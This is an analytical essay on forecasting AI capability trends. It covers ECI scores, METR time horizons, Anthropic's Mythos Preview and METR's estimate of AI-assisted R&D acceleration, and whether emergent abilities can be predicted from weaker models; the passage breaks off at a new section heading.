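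Assuming that there was no jump affects where a fit puts the bend. In Epoch AI's newer data, straight lines through the record-setting scores give about 132.6 for non-reasoning models and 137.3 for reasoning models in September 2024, a jump of nearly 5 points. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A fit that has to join its two lines without a gap will therefore tend to put the bend too early, between February and September. A bend in April is what we would expect if reasoning models brought a jump in September.

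But non-reasoning models seem to have sped up as well. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus set a record with only 126.5. By February 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. Epoch AI reports a rise of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, but that averages the flat year with the faster one that followed. A line that starts at Claude 3 Opus rises by about 11 points a year, not far below the 14 for reasoning models. On this reading, reasoning models raised scores by a large jump but changed the slope fairly little.

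That line starts at a convenient place, just after the flat year, and the flat year may be a measurement error. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score was near the bottom of that range, non-reasoning models were already improving by about 6 points a year before 2024. This series has only one record-setter from before 2024, which is too little data to settle the question.

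Epoch AI doesn't claim to have isolated the cause either. Over the same few months, developers spent more computing power on each answer, used more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. I put most weight on these changes together, and very little on any particular month.

### Could the measures have produced the bend?

ECI and the time horizon both turn passes and failures into a scale, and some critics doubt that "twice as fast" means anything on such scales. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that claims about acceleration need a scale on which one unit is always the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in capability, or the reverse. Compressing the ECI scale above 128,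 so that 15 old points became 8 new ones, would remove the 2024 bend without changing any model's rank.

The choice of tasks is a related problem. A benchmark is informative only if some models pass and others fail, so its makers usually write it with current models in mind. They also prefer tasks that a computer can mark. Developers train hardest on these kinds of task, so an index that keeps adding new benchmarks may increasingly measure whatever developers are working on.

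METR's horizons also depend on the S-shaped curve that links success to task length. METR (2026) tested how much this matters for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. The model occasionally failed very short tasks, which flattened the whole curve. Replacing its results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones made the curve steeper and lowered the horizon to 9 hours, even though the altered results were better. Other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%.

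Most of these alternatives lower the newest horizons more than the older ones, so METR's standard method probably exaggerates growth a little. Horizons rose from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in 1,059 days, which is 7.7 doublings, or one every 138 days. Cutting the last horizon by 35% changes that to one every 150 days. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

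A more serious worry is that models can cross the range from 2 to 30 minutes with little extra ability because, as Nguyen and Fithian found, the tasks in it are all about equally hard for them. GPT-4 was near the bottom of this range in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past the top, at 59 minutes, by February 2025. Models were therefore crossing it when progress seemed to accelerate.

A good reply is that the flat stretch had little effect on the trend METR published, although it would distort a more accurate time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian themselves estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures across all 228 tasks, without converting the result into minutes. After a simple rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length, so it ignores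 the flat stretch and tracks general ability on the suite.

Two other comparisons suggest that the acceleration isn't purely a statistical artefact. Epoch AI used the same kind of S-shaped model for WeirdML and found no acceleration, so the method doesn't automatically produce one. In February 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 three days apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, scored 141.8 on the same index, while GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, scored 137.6. Stretching the scale could change the size of that gap but not which model scored higher.

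Neither comparison resolves the objection about the choice of tasks. There is good evidence for a speed-up on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but only weak evidence on other tasks. Lewis's objection also limits how the numbers can be interpreted, but it matters less for forecasting, because someone predicting the next ECI score needs a rule that holds in ECI points, whether or not a point always represents the same amount of capability.

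### A forecast of a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani drew nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025. An S-curve rises exponentially at first, then almost in a straight line, and finally levels off. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth in hours is fastest, was 6 June 2025, so on this fit the slowdown had already begun.

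They also proposed a reason for it. Their fuller model treats the time horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is a model's ability without reasoning, and "reasoning" is zero for models that don't use it. Each follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of evenly staggered S-curves first grows exponentially, then slows as each part levels off, and finally almost stops growing. In METR's data, the inflection point was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then falls below it. On this view, the recent surge is the steep part of the reasoning curve, and it will end unless another breakthrough starts a new curve.

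The single S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. This comparison is lopsided, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They measured errors in the horizon itself, so missing a recent model by an hour matters far more than missing GPT-2 by a factor of ten. METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, where equal ratios count equally, and reported an R² of 0.98 on that scale. Ge and colleagues also tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. They said that both a plateau and continued exponential growth were plausible.

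Later models give a fairer test of the single S-curve. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 138 minutes, so the ceiling should be at most about 4.6 hours. GPT-5's horizon was 1.55 times as long on the enlarged suite, which would raise the ceiling to about 7 hours. Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper, reached 12 hours. That result refuted the single curve only weakly at the time, because METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to that ceiling, without the publicly available tasks.

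The two-part model lasted longer. If reasoning was halfway to its ceiling in June 2026 and base ability had little left to gain, roughly one more doubling was possible. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from GPT-5 gives about 7 hours for early July 2026, so the plateau should be near 14 hours, or 21 hours after the same adjustment for the enlarged suite.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and warned in their full title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling every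 3.6 months.

A working week is around 40 hours, which is nearly twice the rough ceiling of 21 and about what the exponential predicted. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have reached 40 hours in late September 2026. The plateau has not appeared, although the new tasks make the comparison approximate and the two forecasts had been diverging for less than five months. Ge and colleagues could still argue that a newer breakthrough has started a third curve. That would be consistent with the theory, but using the theory to forecast would require defining beforehand what counts as a breakthrough.

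The November doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't show a second acceleration, because it is about 110 days, which is within the January interval of 107 to 161 days. METR (2026) had also noted that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, or one doubling every 3.5 months. Individual developers may have departed from the trend at other times, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports one case.

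### Judgement and real work

In its update, METR also tested models on work that is hard to mark automatically, and they did badly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with the idea that training on checkable answers drove the acceleration. They don't show that judgement is improving more slowly, because we can't calculate a rate of improvement from scores at a single date.

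Data from inside AI companies raise a similar doubt. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with success on real tasks at OpenAI and Google, using OpenAI data from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026). Extrapolating METR's time horizons from ECI scores gave a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, at an 80% success rate. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

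These figures can't be compared directly with METR's working week, which uses a 50% success rate, because a stricter standard shortens horizons. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours at 50% but only a little over one hour at 80%. The gaps also depend on which models are compared. When Naam compared the companies' measurements with extrapolations for the same models, the gaps shrank to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

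Those gaps are still enormous, and they have several possible causes. Real assignments are messier than benchmark tasks, and the extrapolation from ECI may be wrong. Some real requests may also be impossible to complete as written. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at any task length.

The length of task an AI agent can complete depends heavily on the kind of task. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can complete some tasks of that length under human direction and still fail so often on ordinary tasks that its 80% horizon is no more than a few minutes.

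For forecasting, the growth of the real-work horizon matters more than its level. If it were always one-thirtieth of the benchmark horizon, both would double at the same rate, and the 2024 acceleration would apply to real work as well. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the ratio doesn't seem to be constant. But this period is short and begins almost two years after the first reasoning models, so it can't show whether AI's performance on real work also sped up in 2024.

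## Is one surprising model an outlier or a new trend?

Forecasters had more than a year of later models to help them judge the 2024 acceleration, but in April 2026 they had to judge a possible new break from one model. That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and offered only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. Its general capability score was also well above the trend for Anthropic's models.

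Anthropic tracks general capability with AECI, its own version of ECI. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results link these to Epoch AI's public data, so scores on the two indexes can't be compared directly.

To check for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 1 means no change. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. Moving the break ten weeks later, to Opus 4.6, more than doubles the ratio to 4.28 on the same scores, with growth rising from 15.7 points a year to 67.4.

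### Why the ratio was so unstable

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 61 days before it announced Mythos Preview. That is a sixth of a year, so a one-point error in the difference between their scores changes the slope by six points a year, more than a third of the old growth rate.

The standard error of a slope is the noise in each score divided by √Σ(t − t̄)², where t is each model's release date and t̄ is the average date. With only a few models released close together, the sum is small and the standard error is large. Suppose AECI scores are as noisy as frontier ECI scores, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and a new model comes out every two months. The slope of a separate line through the newest models would then have these margins of error.

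| Models on the new line | 90% margin on the slope, in points a year |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±25 |
| 3 | ±13 |
| 4 | ±8 |
| 6 | ±4 |

With two models, an analyst couldn't tell a doubling of the old rate from no change at all.

The measured speed-up depends as much on the announcement date as on the score. Anthropic refitted the old trend to eight models up to Opus 4.6 when it released Opus 4.7 later that April. The slope was 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, scores had risen by about 8 points in 61 days, or 48 points a year, which is 3.6 times the old slope. That ratio would have been 2.4 if Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score a month later, and 7.2 if it had done so a month earlier. Developers choose announcement dates partly for commercial and safety reasons, so a ratio that changes this much with the date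 is a poor measure of the pace of research.

There is also a selection problem. Mythos Preview's surprisingly high score prompted people to ask whether the trend had broken, and such scores are more likely than usual to contain a lucky error. If the new line starts just before that score, nearly all of the error goes into the new slope. There was little evidence of a break before Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's time-horizon trend at a 50% success rate, well within the error margins, and on or slightly below it at 80%.

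Even a perfectly measured score would have fitted an outlier, a level shift or a slope change equally well. The ratio is an estimate of how much the slope changed, assuming that it did.

### What Opus 4.7 showed

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the usual scatter. That looks like what we would see if Mythos Preview were an outlier, but the trend tracks record scores, and Opus 4.7 didn't set a record.

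Developers often release models that score below the record. Epoch AI lists 13 models for April 2026, not counting Mythos Preview, and only GPT-5.5 Pro set a record on the public index. The other 12 are not evidence that the frontier had slowed. Opus 4.7 belonged to a smaller model family than Mythos Preview, so it would probably have scored lower even if Mythos Preview had started a lasting acceleration. The nine days between the two releases were also too short for the public version of Mythos Preview to have helped build Opus 4.7, although Anthropic had probably been using Mythos Preview internally for longer.

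The evidence from Opus 4.7 is weak because every serious explanation predicted roughly the same score. Suppose a score near the old trend line had a 70% chance if Mythos Preview was an outlier and a 60% chance if it was the first of a new, larger kind of model. After seeing such a score, someone who had thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of an outlier only from 50% to 54%. Opus 4.7's score did count against the possibility that Anthropic had found an improvement that immediately raised the scores of all its models.

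Later models were more informative. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. It scored 162.5 on the public ECI, compared with 157.7 for Opus 4.8, which had come out 12 days earlier. In July, Opus 5 scored 161.6. A measurement error in Mythos Preview's score would not explain why a second model of its class scored so far above the Opus line, or why the Opus line rose to nearly the same level within four months.

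The jump looks much smaller when compared with the whole industry. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro, which was nearly seven weeks older, by only 0.8 points, and was within about a point of Epoch AI's trend for record-setting reasoning models. It would have surprised a forecaster who used only Anthropic's models as the reference class, but not one who used all developers' models. However, the argument started with the score of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. If that model was about as capable as Fable 5, it was roughly three points above the industry trend in April.

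### Was the jump in hacking real?

Anthropic had made its strongest claims about cybersecurity, and outsiders soon disputed them. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several security benchmarks, yet the release of GPT-5.5 had not led to a wave of attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of ECI. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can write an exploit, a way of using a known weakness to break into or take control of a program.

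On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would have reached its score in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Because two models from different developers, released within weeks of each other, were both above the line, an error peculiar to one model is a less likely explanation. However, the intervals overlap, and two models can't establish a new slope.

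The sceptics had missed the gap for two reasons. One was that Mythos Preview had two versions. Some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during development, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, it completed a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. Epoch AI couldn't include this result in its index because the institute hadn't published the model's average progress.

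The other reason was that several benchmarks in the comparison were saturated, or so easy for both models that their scores could barely differ. In the S-shaped equation behind ECI, an improvement that raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a hard benchmark raises it only from 95% to 98% on an easy one. Faulty questions can hide even that small gain. Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of 1,507 old software flaws, have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw, so a perfect model might score only 95%.

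The gap became visible when researchers released harder tests. One of them, ExploitGym, asks models to gain control of real software through 898 known flaws. Its makers estimated that this is possible for only 60–70% of the flaws, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score. It found similar results with any maximum of 50% or more. Whether a new model seems to break a trend can therefore depend on whether a hard enough test exists when it comes out.

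Finding flaws is a separate skill from exploiting them, and the evidence for a jump in finding them is weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The spike coincided with both Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave its partners access to the model and up to $100 million in credits to search their software. Organisations might have found just as many flaws with an older model if they had spent several times as much on looking.

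One case suggests that earlier tools were already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four that turned out not to be real. Elsewhere, users said the model raised few false alarms, which is valuable because people have to check each report. To separate the model's skill from the effect of spending, someone would have to run Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI concluded that the advance was large in writing exploits but unclear in finding flaws.

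### METR's estimate after a year

By autumn, Anthropic had many more models to compare, including unreleased ones. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

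The central estimate almost matches the lower of Anthropic's two ratios from April, which puts the break at Opus 4.5. The higher ratio, 4.28, is well outside the interval. Slope estimates usually settle in this way as more models are added. The unreleased models are also evidence against the simplest alternative to a slope change, a single jump at Mythos with no change in the growth rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that such a jump could explain the results if only the public models are counted. The newer internal models perform too well for that explanation, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

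The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred analysis. The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable ways of choosing and weighting the data, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

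When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The public ECI scores give a similar result. A straight line through Epoch AI's record-setting reasoning models rises by about 12.7 points a year up to early October 2025, and a second line rises by about 17.3 a year from then until June 2026, 1.4 times as fast. But the first line is based on only seven records and the second on six, and the difference between their slopes wouldn't be statistically significant even if the analyst had chosen the date in advance. The evidence for a recent break is therefore much better for Anthropic than for the industry as a whole.

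Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers of the public report can see the AECI scores and judge whether growth sped up, but they mostly have to rely on METR's explanation of why.

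The cause matters for policy as well as forecasting, because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

### AI assistance

One explanation is that Anthropic's researchers now work much faster because AI does part of their work. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, this implies it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

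AI assistance is a poor explanation for Mythos Preview itself. In April, Anthropic interviewed the people who had worked on the model and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, done with earlier, weaker AI tools. The case for AI assistance depends on later models. Without some new source of progress, growth should have slowed after Mythos Preview, but METR's data show that it didn't.

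Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help researchers would need. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on methods that get more out of that computing power. If each usually contributes half of the growth in capability, and capability is to grow twice as fast while computing power grows at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast. If methods usually contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

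Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so with the same computing power, research output rises with the square root of labour. To find improvements two to three times as fast, researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally report that the newest internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

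The same arithmetic gives a smaller effect for April. Staff who answered an informal survey that month said Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The square root of four is two, so if methods contribute half of all growth, total progress would be 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic also put the effect below a factor of two. Both surveys are weak evidence, since people are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken them without help, and those who gain most may be the most likely to answer. The calculation shows only that a doubling is possible if the newer survey answers are roughly right.

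### A larger model and a smaller change in slope

A second explanation combines a jump with a milder acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways with help from Claude Opus 5.5. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted the scores quite well. So did a version in which growth sped up to 1.69 times the earlier rate ten weeks after the early Mythos checkpoint, to give researchers time to use the new model.

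The natural explanation for such a jump is model size. Anthropic's largest models before Mythos Preview belonged to the Opus family, and a developer that introduces a larger family gets a one-off gain. If an analyst allows only for a change in slope when the data contain a jump, the fitted line has to steepen to reach the later scores. Part of METR's 1.9 could therefore come from a jump.

METR's finding on training compute makes this harder to defend, since a much larger model should have used much more compute. dprkay suggests that both could be true if Mythos Preview used about as much compute as the long-run trend predicted, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used less. Mythos Preview would then look like a jump from those two models, even though compute stayed on trend over the year as a whole. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this without the figures for each model.

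The Opus models have been catching up with the Mythos models. When dprkay left out Mythos models, the rest improved by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for a line that includes Mythos. The two lines would soon meet, so one of the rates has to change. Anthropic may have been training Opus models on the outputs of Mythos models, which would help Opus catch up quickly but wouldn't raise the frontier. If so, a forecaster who extended the steep Opus line would be treating a temporary catch-up as a lasting growth rate.

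### A speed-up that reached Anthropic late

After METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a third explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short comments begun that year. Looking at each developer separately, nostalgebraist argues that the industry-wide break of 2024 was really a break in OpenAI's trend, which nearly matched the industry's because OpenAI was ahead for much of the following year. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their growth rate also roughly doubled. On this view, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI did.

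The public scores for 2024 fit this account. OpenAI's best score rose from 129.1 in August to 142.7 in December, when it released o1, while Anthropic's rose from 130.0 in June to 134.3 in October. The account also explains why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers are included. If OpenAI was already growing at the faster rate, Anthropic's acceleration would mostly have brought it level with OpenAI, and the industry's frontier would have changed less. The account doesn't require a new cause either, since AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's doubling.

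The timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points more than Anthropic's previous best. Over the next seven months, Anthropic's best score rose by only 5.1 points. If reasoning models caused the speed-up, it should have started in February and continued through the summer. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic substantially increased its reinforcement learning in late 2025, well after it began training reasoning models. That is plausible, but developers rarely publish how much computing power they use for each kind of training. One Anthropic researcher quoted in METR's report favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted the cause.

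### What later scores could settle

The three explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts.

| Main cause | Anthropic's growth | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | Stays near twice the old rate, or rises further as AI improves | Speed up when they have equally useful AI |
| Larger model, milder slope change | About 1.6 or 1.7 times the old rate, plus a jump with each larger family | Jump when they introduce larger models |
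| Reinforcement learning that arrived late | Stays near twice the old rate and doesn't rise further | OpenAI doesn't speed up a second time |

OpenAI's scores allow a rough check of the last row. Without the more expensive Pro versions, the scores of its leading models rose from 142.7 for o1 in December 2024 to 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and then to 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. That is 11.5 points a year and then 12.0, with no sign of a second speed-up. With the Pro versions included, scores rose about 13 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and then 21 points a year to GPT-5.5 Pro the following April. So the answer depends on which models are included, as it did with Anthropic's slope ratio. METR hasn't published a comparable study of OpenAI's unreleased models, where a recent acceleration would show up first.

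Distinguishing a doubling of the growth rate from a jump with a smaller increase in the rate will take longer. If the old rate was 15 points a year, the first forecast (1.9 times the old rate) gives about 29 points a year and the second (1.65 times) gives about 25. After six months the two forecasts differ by two points, which is within the usual error of a single score. With one new frontier model every two months and noise of 1.8 points, it would take about a year to tell them apart, even if the analyst knew exactly where both lines started.

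A further acceleration would be easier to see. If growth rose by another half, from 29 points a year to about 43, the change would be about as large as a doubling from 14 points a year. It should show up in about four months. Continued growth at 29 points a year would fit nostalgebraist's account better than Cotra's expectation that AI assistance will compound. It wouldn't rule out AI assistance, because researchers may need more and more help to maintain the same pace as ideas become harder to find.

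Some of the redacted evidence could distinguish between these causes sooner. If AI assistance is the main cause, Anthropic's methods should have been improving faster even among models of the same size. If Mythos Preview's advantage came mainly from a jump in size, most of it should disappear in a comparison with Opus models trained with the same computing power.

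## Can abilities that appear suddenly be predicted from weaker models?

The trends in ECI and time horizons connect scores that were already rising. On some tasks, though, no existing model does better than chance, so there is no trend to extend. A forecaster has to predict whether the next model will also score at chance or will suddenly be able to do the task.

One property of language models is very predictable. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its training loss measures how badly it does this. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 10%, the loss is 2.3 nats, the unit of loss, and if it was 20%, the loss is 1.6. The average loss over a large amount of text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power:

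L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. Researchers call formulas like this scaling laws. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting this one to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fit accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

But the loss is an average over all kinds of text. A forecaster who knows that it will fall from 1.8 nats to 1.7 still doesn't know whether the new model will add four-digit numbers correctly.

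### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It lists dozens of examples in models from several developers. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero as training compute rose by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

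Experts can also draw the wrong conclusion when scores don't improve with model size. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be responsible. Google later trained PaLM without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed. Increasing PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, with about ten times the compute, was enough to bring it above chance.

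The size at which an ability appears can differ between families of models. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance, while GPT-3 and Google's earlier LaMDA, both more than twice its size, scored near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason. The threshold measured in one family is therefore a poor predictor of the threshold in another.

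### When every step has to be right

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
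|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Accuracy per step rises by about a quarter, while success on the whole task rises more than eightfold. The same arithmetic applies to an answer of m tokens that must all be correct. If the loss per token follows a scaling law in the number of parameters N, then

p = exp(−(N₀/N)^β) and success ≈ p^m

where N₀ and β are positive constants. The logarithm of the success rate is then −m times the loss, so it changes as smoothly as the loss does. But on an ordinary graph, the success rate stays near zero and then shoots up, and the effect is stronger for longer answers.

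Small tests exaggerate the jump. A model with a 0.50 chance of getting each step right gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would score zero on a 100-question test 91% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers instead of marking each answer entirely right or wrong, the jump became a smooth rise. With many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the original right-or-wrong marking.

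They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that was the source of many of the claimed examples. Over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that Jason Wei had marked as emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, both of which give full credit or none. The tests, about 40 scoring rules and ten model families also make nearly 90,000 combinations in which to look for a jump, so some jumps would occur by chance.

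In another experiment, researchers deliberately produced sudden jumps in ability. Small image-recognition networks improved steadily with size when scored on one image at a time, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the networks had to classify several images correctly to get any credit.

The jump is still real for anyone who needs all ten steps. When a model's accuracy per step improves from 0.80 to 0.95, its chance of completing all ten rises from about one in ten to about six in ten. If the scoring explanation is right, though, a forecaster could have predicted this jump by tracking accuracy per step.

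### What the scoring rule doesn't explain

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. They noted that scoring by exact match can hide gradual progress, and found that the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks was already improving in small models that still scored near chance. But they couldn't use those losses to predict the size at which models would begin to succeed. They also pointed out that many emergent tasks are classification tasks, where the model gives a single answer, so there are no success rates for separate steps to multiply together.

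Scoring may explain sudden jumps on multiple-choice questions, because a model can gradually give the right answer more probability but gets no credit until that answer overtakes the others. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored some of LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. But in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used a continuous measure based on probabilities and still found a flat stretch followed by a sudden rise on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

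*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies one reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A model spreads its probability over every token it could produce, but the test compares only the listed options. Suppose a weak model gives the right option 0.2% and the three wrong ones 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.1%. A stronger model gives the right option 2%, ten times as much, but gives the wrong ones 4%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The right option still has only 29% of the probability given to the four options, and the model still picks a wrong answer. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options too.

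The researchers tested how scoring affects predictability in five families of models by calculating the correlation between training compute and the score on each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the right answer, but for only 40% when they used the right answer's share of the probability given to all the listed options. Switching to the Brier score made almost no difference, and scoring answers as simply right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

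A smooth hidden measure helps a forecaster only if they know in advance what it is and how it relates to success. Suppose earlier models got each step of a task right 70%, 75% and then 80% of the time, and the forecaster expects 85% next. The next model would then complete the whole task about 20% of the time if it has ten steps, but only about 4% if it has 20. For a simple sum, the number of steps is fairly obvious and anyone can grade each digit. For a task like breaking into a computer network, nobody knows beforehand which steps a future model will take or how to grade them all.

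After an ability has appeared, researchers can search through many measures until they find one that had been rising smoothly. That may explain the jump, but it doesn't show that anyone could have picked the right measure beforehand. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say only that some claimed emergent abilities are mirages, and leave open the possibility that others are real.

### Trends that reversed

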